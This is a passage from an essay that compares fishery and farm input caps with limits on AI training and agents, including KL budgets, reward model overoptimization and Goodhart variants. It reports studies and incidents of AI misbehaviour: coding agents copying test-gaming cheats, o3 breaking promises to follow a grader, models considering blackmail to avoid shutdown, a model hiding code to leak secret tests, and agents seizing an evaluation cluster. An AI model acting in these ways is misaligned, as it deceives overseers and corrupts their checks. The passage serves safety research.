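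How the company introduces the limit affects which of these figures to expect. If it doesn't tell the agent, the cost should be 9.3 cents or less, with more unfinished answers. If it shows the agent a running count, the cost should be somewhat higher and the answers better, as Liu and colleagues found. The largest shift should come if the company trains the agent under the limit and rewards only correct answers, since the agent then has no penalty for longer reasoning or fuller calls. In that case, accuracy should fall least on questions the agent can work out for itself and most on those that depend on looking things up.

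To check the forecast, the company should record tokens per call, the cost of each call and accuracy, both for this agent and for one with the same training but no limit. The comparison is needed because reasoning can get longer even when there is no limit. In *PRIOR*, the model that started from the examples with the most calls wrote 266 tokens before its first call at the beginning of reinforcement learning and 385 at the end.

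If the forecast proves right, the company could limit total spending per question instead of the number of calls, which would be a composite cap weighted by actual prices. This cap still wouldn't constrain accuracy, so an agent could always save money by guessing.

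## Limits on optimization: the KL budget in model training

To protect the quality of a model's answers, developers often limit something other than spending: how far training may change the model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each response a score, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it becomes less reliable as training makes the language model's responses less like the ones people compared.

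Developers measure the change by KL divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gives output x, and P(x) is the probability after training. If training removes half of the model's outputs (by probability) and doubles the probability of each of the others, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Developers usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, and some adjust the multiple to keep the divergence near a target, called a KL budget.

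A KL budget is an input cap. It limits how far training can move a model from its starting point, and is meant to limit the harm from the reward model's errors. Nobody can measure that harm without fresh human judgments. The main input left uncapped is which outputs become more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training with faulty automatic graders, notes that a KL penalty bounds the size of a change but not its direction. As with a vessel day, the result of a nat therefore depends on how it is used, and it can add a lot of true quality or none.

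### The 2022 experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a language model's reward changes with each nat of KL divergence from its starting point. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and measured the gold reward throughout.

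They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Its divergence follows from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. It rises to 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the model step by step.

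With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

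Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. Suppose, with invented coefficients, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then peaks at 6.25 nats with a gold reward of 1.25. Reinforcement learning reaches only 0.91 at 6.25 nats and peaks at about 106 nats with a gold reward of 1.55. A KL budget that suits one method is therefore much too tight or too loose for the other. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

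Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward and reduced its later decline. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the size of the language model hardly mattered. A KL penalty worked like stopping early. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. This looks like effort creep in a fishery, except that the extra recorded catch is only an error in the scales. Gao and colleagues warned that the result for the KL penalty might depend on their training settings.

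*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The curve had half the error of a quadratic curve when both were fitted to the rates at which a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's responses.

### How large a budget the data can support

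The 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how the budget should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a budget of K nats and M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

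σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. For the 1.8 nats of best-of-16, the first term allows a gain of 1.92σ. A perfect judge who picks the best of 16 would gain 1.77σ, so best-of-n comes close to the limit when the scores are right. Doubling the gain takes four times the budget.

The second term sets a ceiling that more KL cannot raise. A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, adding about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. Beyond that point the bound is flat, so more optimization cannot help, but the bound does not measure how much harm it will do.

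Aouad and colleagues tested how gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gold reward achievable with each proxy grew roughly as √(ln M), which fitted far better than M or √M. For the smallest proxy, however, ln M fitted about as well, so developers can rely more on the growth being slow than on the exact formula.

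### Rare outputs with enormous errors

These results assume that a small budget buys only a small gain in score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail badly. They write the proxy reward as true value plus error,

U = V + X

and ask what happens when X is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough. Formally, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

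Suppose that one output in a million is worthless but scores 1,000 points too high. Training raises its probability to 1 percent and scales everything else down slightly. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

The average score rises by about 10 points, and average true quality falls by 1 percent of the gap between an ordinary output and a worthless one. This takes less than a twentieth of the KL used by best-of-16.

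Larger errors make the trick cheaper. If an error of t points has a probability of 1/t², a trained model can gain about 10 points in any of these ways:

| Error in the score | Starting probability | Probability after training | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 nats |
| 1,000 points | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.08 nats |
| 10,000 points | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.01 nats |

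The KL divergence needed for a given gain in average score approaches zero as the errors grow. So for any heavy-tailed error, any KL budget above zero, however small, allows a model with an enormous average score and about the same true quality as the starting model.

With light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, raising the average score through rarer, larger errors takes more KL divergence. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, raising the average by a point through occasional errors of 5 points takes about 2.5 nats, and through errors of 10 points about 5. Shifting the whole distribution up by a point takes only half a nat. A small KL budget therefore keeps the change in score small. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

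Kwa and colleagues also describe how a fixed budget might backfire. If a model can vary the quality of its responses, how often it exploits an error and how large an error it exploits, it can still score higher after using up the KL budget. It would exploit larger errors, and either lower the quality of its responses or exploit errors less often. Kwa and colleagues think quality would probably suffer most. Acreage caps were supposed to cause the same kind of substitution, and here the unrestricted input is the size of the error. This is an informal argument rather than a measurement.

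### What real reward models show

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely contain the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for strings that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best string they found 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.026. The chat model was so unlikely to write that string that the gain did not justify the divergence. A search cannot cover every possible string, but the catastrophic case seemed unlikely for these models.

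That does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in Gao's reward models depended on true quality. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post about the same mathematical model, also finds independence implausible, since people worry about Goodhart's law precisely when a proxy behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of the mean. Those errors are also normal, and therefore light-tailed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation twice that of quality. Overrated ordinary responses eventually displace excellent ones at the top of the ranking, and selecting harder cannot raise average quality more than about one standard deviation above the mean.

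El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form and drop the assumption of independence. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the expected goal at a very high proxy score m is about

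m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the goal rises by 0.8 points for each point of proxy. Among the highest scores the correlation between proxy and goal approaches zero, yet the goal keeps rising. Anyone who watched only the correlation would stop too early.

They also construct a case in which large, heavy-tailed errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In this case, optimization drives the goal to its minimum, and it does so faster when the tail is lighter. A developer therefore cannot judge how dangerous a reward model is from tail weight alone.

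The tails can also change during training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which exploiting the reward model produced heavy-tailed scores. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose sharply and then collapsed. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring measurements come from models not yet trained against those reward models.

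### Running into the limits of what is possible

True reward can also fall when the proxy contains no noise. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a system's behavior by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the behavior in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

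In a two-dimensional example, two numbers, x and y, describe behavior, and both start at zero. The proxy is x, the true reward is x + y, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. Behavior is limited to 2x + y ≤ 4. Training first raises x to 2, which also raises the true reward to 2. Raising x further to 3 requires moving along the boundary to y = −2, which lowers the true reward to 1.

Their rule is to stop training once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ, where the proxy is a vector of length 1 and the angle between it and the true reward is at most θ. In the example, the gain is 1 before the boundary and 0.45 after it. Since sin 45° is 0.71, training stops at the boundary, where the true reward is highest. If the angle were only 20°, the threshold would be 0.34 and training would correctly continue, because the true reward would still be rising.

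Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial tasks, such as finding a way across a grid. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the task, because it guards against the worst reward function within the angle. It also needs a sound estimate of that angle. A KL budget fixes the distance in advance, whereas this rule responds to how much proxy reward the added distance yields, much as the tuna states review catching power every year.

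### Changing the unit

A fisheries authority can count a large vessel's day as a day and a half. Developers can likewise choose a measure that charges more for the changes they fear. The chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

penalizes large increases in rare outputs much more heavily than KL does. Best-of-16 costs 1.84 nats of KL and 7.3 units of χ². Raising a one-in-a-million output to 1 percent costs 0.08 nats but 100 units of χ². A χ² limit loose enough for best-of-16 could still exclude the exploit.

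Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use this measure in training. They assume only that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r on the starting system's behavior, and train for the worst true reward consistent with that. If the proxy rises by g, the true reward rises by at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

with both rewards in standard deviations. For r = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.2 when χ² is 2. When χ² is 5 the formula gives −0.4, so it no longer guarantees an improvement. The guarantee covers only behavior that the starting system sometimes shows, and it depends on knowing r. In tests on five tasks, the method achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier one that also penalized χ² but trusted a single proxy.

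The 2026 paper on heavy tails reports some success with Rényi divergences, a family of measures that can also weight large increases more heavily. In the same experiment, the gold reward typically rose and leveled off instead of collapsing.

Other remedies deal with the direction of the change. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a range of plausible ones and lower the reward where they disagree:

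adjusted reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

β is the weight on the KL penalty. If a response scores 10 on one reward model and 2 on another, the adjusted reward is 2.7 when β is 1. The adjusted reward approaches the average, 6, as β grows, and the lower score, 2, as β shrinks. When β is small, an output that exploits a flaw in one reward model therefore gains little unless it also exploits a flaw in the other.

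Instead of a KL penalty, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses gradient regularization, which steers training toward regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in several experiments.

### Failures without an adversary

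Gao and colleagues classified their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. The gold reward rose more slowly than the proxy from the start, which they attribute to the regressional variant. They attribute the gold reward's later fall mainly to the extremal variant, because normal, independent noise alone would never cause it. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer ones are better, and training then pushes length beyond the range where that is true.

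Length can also fail as a proxy through the causal variant of Goodhart's law. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may reward length itself, and training then adds words without adding information. Majka and colleagues list this kind of hidden common cause as one of three causal structures that can separate a proxy from its goal. Gao and colleagues could not have distinguished the causal variant from the regressional one in their data.

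The heavy-tailed case of Kwa and colleagues is regressional Goodhart when the errors are independent of true value. The turn at the boundary in Karwowski and colleagues' account is closest to an extremal change of regime, although the available directions change there while both reward functions stay the same. The wider gap between proxy and gold rewards under a KL penalty is causal in the broad sense, since it appeared when the developers added the penalty, but it did no measurable harm to the gold reward.

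The gold reward can fall without an adversary. Best-of-n sampling is the clearest example because it never trains the language model against the reward model. The model writes n responses as usual, and a program sorts them by score. Nothing in the process pursues a goal of its own or responds to the limit, yet the gold reward still rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning does change the model, but it only has to make high-scoring outputs more likely, whether their scores are right or wrong. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of them.

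### Arguments for limiting optimization itself

Some researchers want a limit on optimization regardless of how divergence is measured. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed objective defined on outcomes. It contrasts a robot that acts at random, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective. The second robot rearranges the world to suit its objective, and almost all such worlds are bad for people. An objective learned from limited human feedback lies somewhere in between, but under the paper's conditions it still leads to catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

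In this model, the agent's competence creates the danger, so limiting its capability prevents the catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with the right limit produces valuable outcomes, not just harmless ones. A developer would still have to find that limit for a real system. The argument also applies only to agents that fully optimize a fixed objective over outcomes, not to those trained to imitate human actions.

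In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. Finding it would require knowing how the errors in the objective are distributed, which in turn requires a precise statement of the goal, and developers don't have one. They call for a principled limit on how far general-purpose AI is optimized, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

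The arguments for caution are stronger than those for any particular limit. Maier and colleagues treat harmful over-optimization as a plausible default, but the theorems they rely on cover specific distributions, and the results of Majka and El-Mhamdi depend heavily on how errors relate to the goal. If developers cannot know the point at which further optimization becomes harmful, they also cannot know how large a safety margin they need. They can look for that point during training by collecting fresh human judgments and returning to an earlier copy of the model when quality drops. Maier and colleagues worry most about systems that would resist such a correction, because discovering the point only after passing it would then be too late.

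## Where fishers and farmers are poor models for AI systems

An AI system that resisted correction would resemble a fishing company more closely than best-of-n sampling does, because it would have aims of its own. How much developers can learn from fisheries and farms depends partly on whether trained systems have such aims. The analogy amounts to this argument:

1. Caps on people fail because those people want what the cap restrains.
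2. A trained AI system also wants what its cap restrains.
3. The system has free inputs, as fishers and farmers do.
4. Therefore, caps on AI systems will fail in the same way.

British Columbia's gillnet-troll boats show that people who want the outcome will defeat a cap only if they can also replace the capped input at a price worth paying. The opening premise leaves out this condition, so it is too strong. With the condition added, the argument can show at most that caps on AI systems will fail where substitutes work well and take few resources to use.

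### Rivalry over a shared stock

Competition explains part of the failure in fisheries. In the earlier example of 50 boats, an owner who catches an extra tonne bears only 0.03 of the 1.5 tonnes that the fleet loses later. If one company owned all 50 boats, it would bear the whole loss and end up half a tonne worse off, so it would leave the fish in the sea even without a cap.

Wheat growers without price support are in a similar position. Suppose the price falls by 3 percent when the national harvest grows by 1 percent. A company that owned every wheat farm would lose about 2 percent of its revenue by growing 1 percent more. One small grower has no noticeable effect on the price, so it would gain nearly 1 percent in revenue by growing 1 percent more.

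Rivalry also drives up spending on free inputs when the total catch is fixed, as a catch limit nearly fixed it for Pacific halibut. Suppose n owners divide a catch worth V in proportion to what each spends on gear. An owner who spends g while the others spend G between them earns

profit = V × g / (g + G) − g

If each of n owners chooses the most profitable amount of gear, together they spend V(n − 1)/n on it, where V is the value of the catch. Two owners spend half the value of the catch on gear, and 50 owners spend 98 percent of it. A sole owner would buy only the gear needed to land the fish.

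A single AI agent has no rivals for the tokens it uses, so a cap on it is less likely to fail for this reason. It can still fail, because the owner in the two-input example undid about a third of the expected cut without any competitors. Rivalry gives people more reason to substitute, but the uncapped input affects the outcome in the same way with or without it.

Competition can return when a developer runs many copies of a model under one shared cap. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that copies of a reward-seeking model would generally not share a goal, since each would care only about the reward for its own current actions. Suppose 100 copies share 1,000 searches, and training has rewarded each copy only for its own answers. A copy that searches heavily then improves its own answer but leaves fewer searches for the others.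 The developer can prevent this competition by giving each copy ten searches of its own, which is much easier than dividing a fish stock among boats.

### Imitation between agents

Workarounds can also spread through a group whose members have nothing to compete for. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The agents were told not to tailor code to particular test inputs and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

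In most experiments the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Some could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labeled each submission as accepted or rejected. One agent's success did not reduce another's chances. These results come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
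| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

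These agents broke an explicit rule, whereas a fisher with a longer headrope stays within the law. The experiments therefore show how a workaround could spread, but they don't measure how caps fail. Fishers also copy each other's equipment, but this takes years, while an agent can copy a teammate's method as soon as it opens the record. A developer who tests a cap on one agent at a time may underestimate how often a team will get around it.

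Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The agents may treat the label as permission, which fits the large effect of acceptance, or they may learn a working method from the record, which fits the copying of rejected cheats. Neither explanation requires the agents to have a goal that conflicts with the developer's. Imitation makes failure more likely in groups, but it is weak evidence that the failure is adversarial.

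Unlike fisheries authorities, developers can choose what agents see and can start again with agents that have seen nothing. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39 percent of the time. Warnings from honest agents also helped if they came early. When the record contained an unlabeled cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning in the team chat, but once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning.

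The model matters as well. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

### What the cap restrains and what training rewards

A fishing company wants fish, and the limit on fishing days exists to restrain its catch. Limits on AI agents rarely restrain what the agent is trained to pursue. A developer who allows eight tool calls per question wants to restrain spending, but training does not reward the agent for spending money. Under most spending limits, the expense is a side effect of getting answers right, like the fuel a boat burns on the way to the fishing grounds.

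It is closer to the truth for a KL budget, because training rewards the policy for exploiting errors in the reward model, and the budget is meant to limit that exploitation.

The word "wants" also needs a definition when applied to an AI system. Redwood Research uses "motivation" for a pattern in a model that favors the actions it believes will lead to some result. The term describes how the model's outputs depend on its inputs and helps predict those outputs. A model can have a motivation in this sense without having a long-term goal or anything inside it that resembles a belief or a motive. Researchers can test for a motivation by changing what the model has learned about which actions lead to the result and checking whether its choices change too.

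### Selection without resistance

Training can produce a workaround even if the model has no motivation to get around the limit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track how common a trait becomes during reinforcement learning. When training only changes how often the model makes each kind of attempt, the equation reduces to

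change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is the factor by which training favors that attempt. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if training tends to favor attempts with the trait.

Suppose an agent with a limit of eight tool calls packs several commands into one call in 10 percent of its attempts. Those attempts always succeed, the others succeed half the time, and training favors attempts in proportion to their success, w. The covariance between packing and w is 0.045, and the average of w is 0.55. Dividing the first by the second gives an increase of about 8 percentage points, so packing rises from 10 to 18 percent in one round. After five rounds it reaches 78 percent. Real training increases packing in smaller steps.

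The developer gave no reward for packing, and no attempt involved a decision to evade the limit. In a similar experiment in the paper, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it accompanied good actions and rarer when it accompanied bad ones. A trait that did not appear in any action could not change.

Selection could also lengthen a fishing fleet's nets if boats with short ones went bankrupt. But the owners in the documented cases chose their equipment, so the adversarial label fits them. When training selects a workaround, the failure is causal in the broad sense and needs no adversary. The models that learned to reason outside their thinking blocks show that such a failure isn't necessarily less likely.

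AI researcher Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Turner argued that reinforcement learning of the kind used on language models would not produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained agent need not pursue reward itself. On this account, the agent with eight calls has learned to pack commands, and would keep packing them if the reward disappeared.

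Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that a language model has already learned about reward from its training text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described another possibility, the learned optimizer. Training searches for a system that scores well, and that system may itself search for actions that score well on some objective. That objective has to agree with the developer's only in the situations that come up in training. In one experiment, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, and researchers could see the difference only when they moved the coin.

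The two accounts predict different responses to a new cap. If the developer limits the length of each command, an agent with a fixed habit of packing commands can do only what that habit allows, while a learned optimizer could look for another way around the limit on first encountering it. Learned optimization therefore makes failure more likely under caps absent from training, and makes "adversarial" a fair description if the system's objective conflicts with the developer's.

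### Do trained models seek reward?

A model's behavior usually doesn't show whether it seeks reward or does what its developers intend, because graders mostly reward what developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety evaluation organization Apollo Research, distinguish the two by making reward conflict with what developers intend.

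They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, graders reward code with double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. In the other's, the preferences are the other way around. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

gap = rate of double quotes in the first copy − rate in the second

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The opposing preference is needed because a model that had learned only that graders like double quotes might infer that users like them too, and use them to please users.

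Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader than the earlier ones did, while preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

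In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could finish the task only by using it. This time the documents set honesty against completing the task, with the grader rewarding one and OpenAI's leadership wanting the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
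|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

This is the best evidence so far that training can produce something like the motivation the analogy requires. As a reasonable check on the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. The gaps mostly pointed to the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. But the evidence comes from one training run without safety training, and mainly from coding.

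They also show a motivation to do whatever is graded. This differs from wanting what a cap restrains, as a fishing company wants fish no matter who is checking. The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. A reward-seeking agent limited to eight tool calls would likewise keep its reasoning short if it had learned that graders count the total cost. If graders count only correct answers, it would use every uncapped input that helps. Reward-seeking therefore makes a cap more likely to fail when nobody grades the outcome the cap is meant to control, and less likely when somebody does.

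Longer and more varied training may strengthen this tendency. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a simple mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training covers a wider range of tasks, because working out what the grader will reward can help on all of them. Suppose each success doubles the odds of the behavior that led to it. A general strategy that starts at a million to one against reaches even odds after succeeding on 20 tasks, while the odds of a trick that works on only one of those tasks double just once.

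Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. If so, the varied training that makes models useful would also make fishing companies a better guide to how those models behave.

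An AI system's tendency to cheat can stay confined to graded work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks but otherwise behaved like ordinary Claude, refusing, for example, to help plan a terrorist attack. It could misbehave on such requests too if the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment. A cap that works in ordinary use could therefore fail in a setting that looks like a test, or the reverse.

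### Models trained to follow intent

A developer can train a model to pursue the purpose of its instructions, whereas a government cannot train wheat growers to want a smaller harvest. To the extent that this training works, caps are less likely to fail. An agent that understood the eight-call limit as a way to save money would avoid replacing a cheap call with expensive reasoning. If it still spent too much, it would have misjudged the costs or what the developer wanted, and the failure would not count as adversarial.

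There are signs of progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports on an experiment in which OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and transparency to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in a reward hacking benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 percent. Models from several other companies had rates of 10 percent or more.

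Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, is less reassured. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) argues that current methods produce models that seek high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Low rates on a benchmark cannot settle the disagreement, because a model that seeks reward would also behave well if it recognized that it was being tested. A better test would apply the contrastive method to a finished model with its full safety training, and use documents about limits instead of quotation marks.

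### Gaps in rules and contracts

People's instructions leave a lot out, and other people usually fill the gaps sensibly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function with a contract between people. Contracts are usually incomplete, since they do not specify what to do in every situation. They work because they rest on law, custom and shared expectations outside the contract.

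Input caps on people also rely on law and custom. A limit on fishing days does not forbid a skipper from cutting a rival's nets, but the courts and other skippers would punish it, and most skippers would think it wrong anyway. Many halibut crews even kept to their voluntary stays in port between trips. Records of lengthened headropes and idled fields therefore show how people get around a cap when law and custom already rule out many other ways of doing so.

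An AI agent may not observe those outside limits unless training has taught it to. Without them, it has a wider range of uncapped inputs to use, so failure is more likely and its form is harder to predict. The variant of Goodhart's law may also differ. A skipper who cuts a rival's nets knows that others object, while a model may do something equally harmful only because its objective does not account for it.

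Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can reproduce the way people connect a contract to its surroundings. Chloe Li and colleagues have since tested one possible method, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. They trained models on documents about the reasons for a developer's rules before showing them examples of the right behavior, then measured how often the models considered harmful acts such as blackmail to avoid a shutdown. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54 to 7 percent, compared with 14 percent under an existing method that trains models to reason about written rules.

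In the experiment, rules with explanations also carried over to new situations better than rules alone. Models that had only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. This suggests that a developer who sets a cap should tell the agent what the cap is for, such as keeping the cost of each answer under 10 cents. But Li and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, where a reward for correct answers would work against the explanation.

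### The cost, speed and visibility of substitutes

AI systems also have free inputs, but these differ from nets and fertilizer in how quickly they can change. Replacing a hull may take a year or more, and the owner pays for it over many years. An agent can write another 400 tokens of reasoning in seconds. A cap on a fleet may therefore work for several seasons before owners adjust, while an agent that knows about a limit can adjust during its first task.

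Training also samples far more alternatives than fishers can try. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a way around a cap. A fleet of 50 boats, each trying one new method a year, would take about 200 years on average to find it. A training step that samples 16,000 attempts would have an 80 percent chance of finding it. This comparison overstates training's advantage, because fishers don't experiment at random and can buy inventions from elsewhere. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four environments with different built-in loopholes, and according to its abstract, the models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

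If the training objective doesn't penalize length, training favors writing as much text as helps the model score well, even before a developer caps another input. Some of the extra text that appears after a cap would therefore have appeared anyway. This background growth, which lies outside the four variants, will make up more of the shortfall than it does in a fishery, where owners buy an expensive net only when the limit makes it worthwhile.

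Developers can see most substitutes more easily than a fisheries authority can. They can store every token and tool call, whereas someone has to go to the harbor to measure a headrope. This makes failures easier to correct if the developer looks at the right records. But it is harder to see why a model did something. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes.

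Developers wouldn't think to list a few of the free inputs. When the evaluation nonprofit METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. A fishing boat has no comparable access to the office that counts its days at sea. Such access makes failure more likely, and it can let a system move from lawfully substituting inputs to corrupting the count itself, which is plainly adversarial if the system is pursuing its own goal.

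### Developers and fisheries authorities

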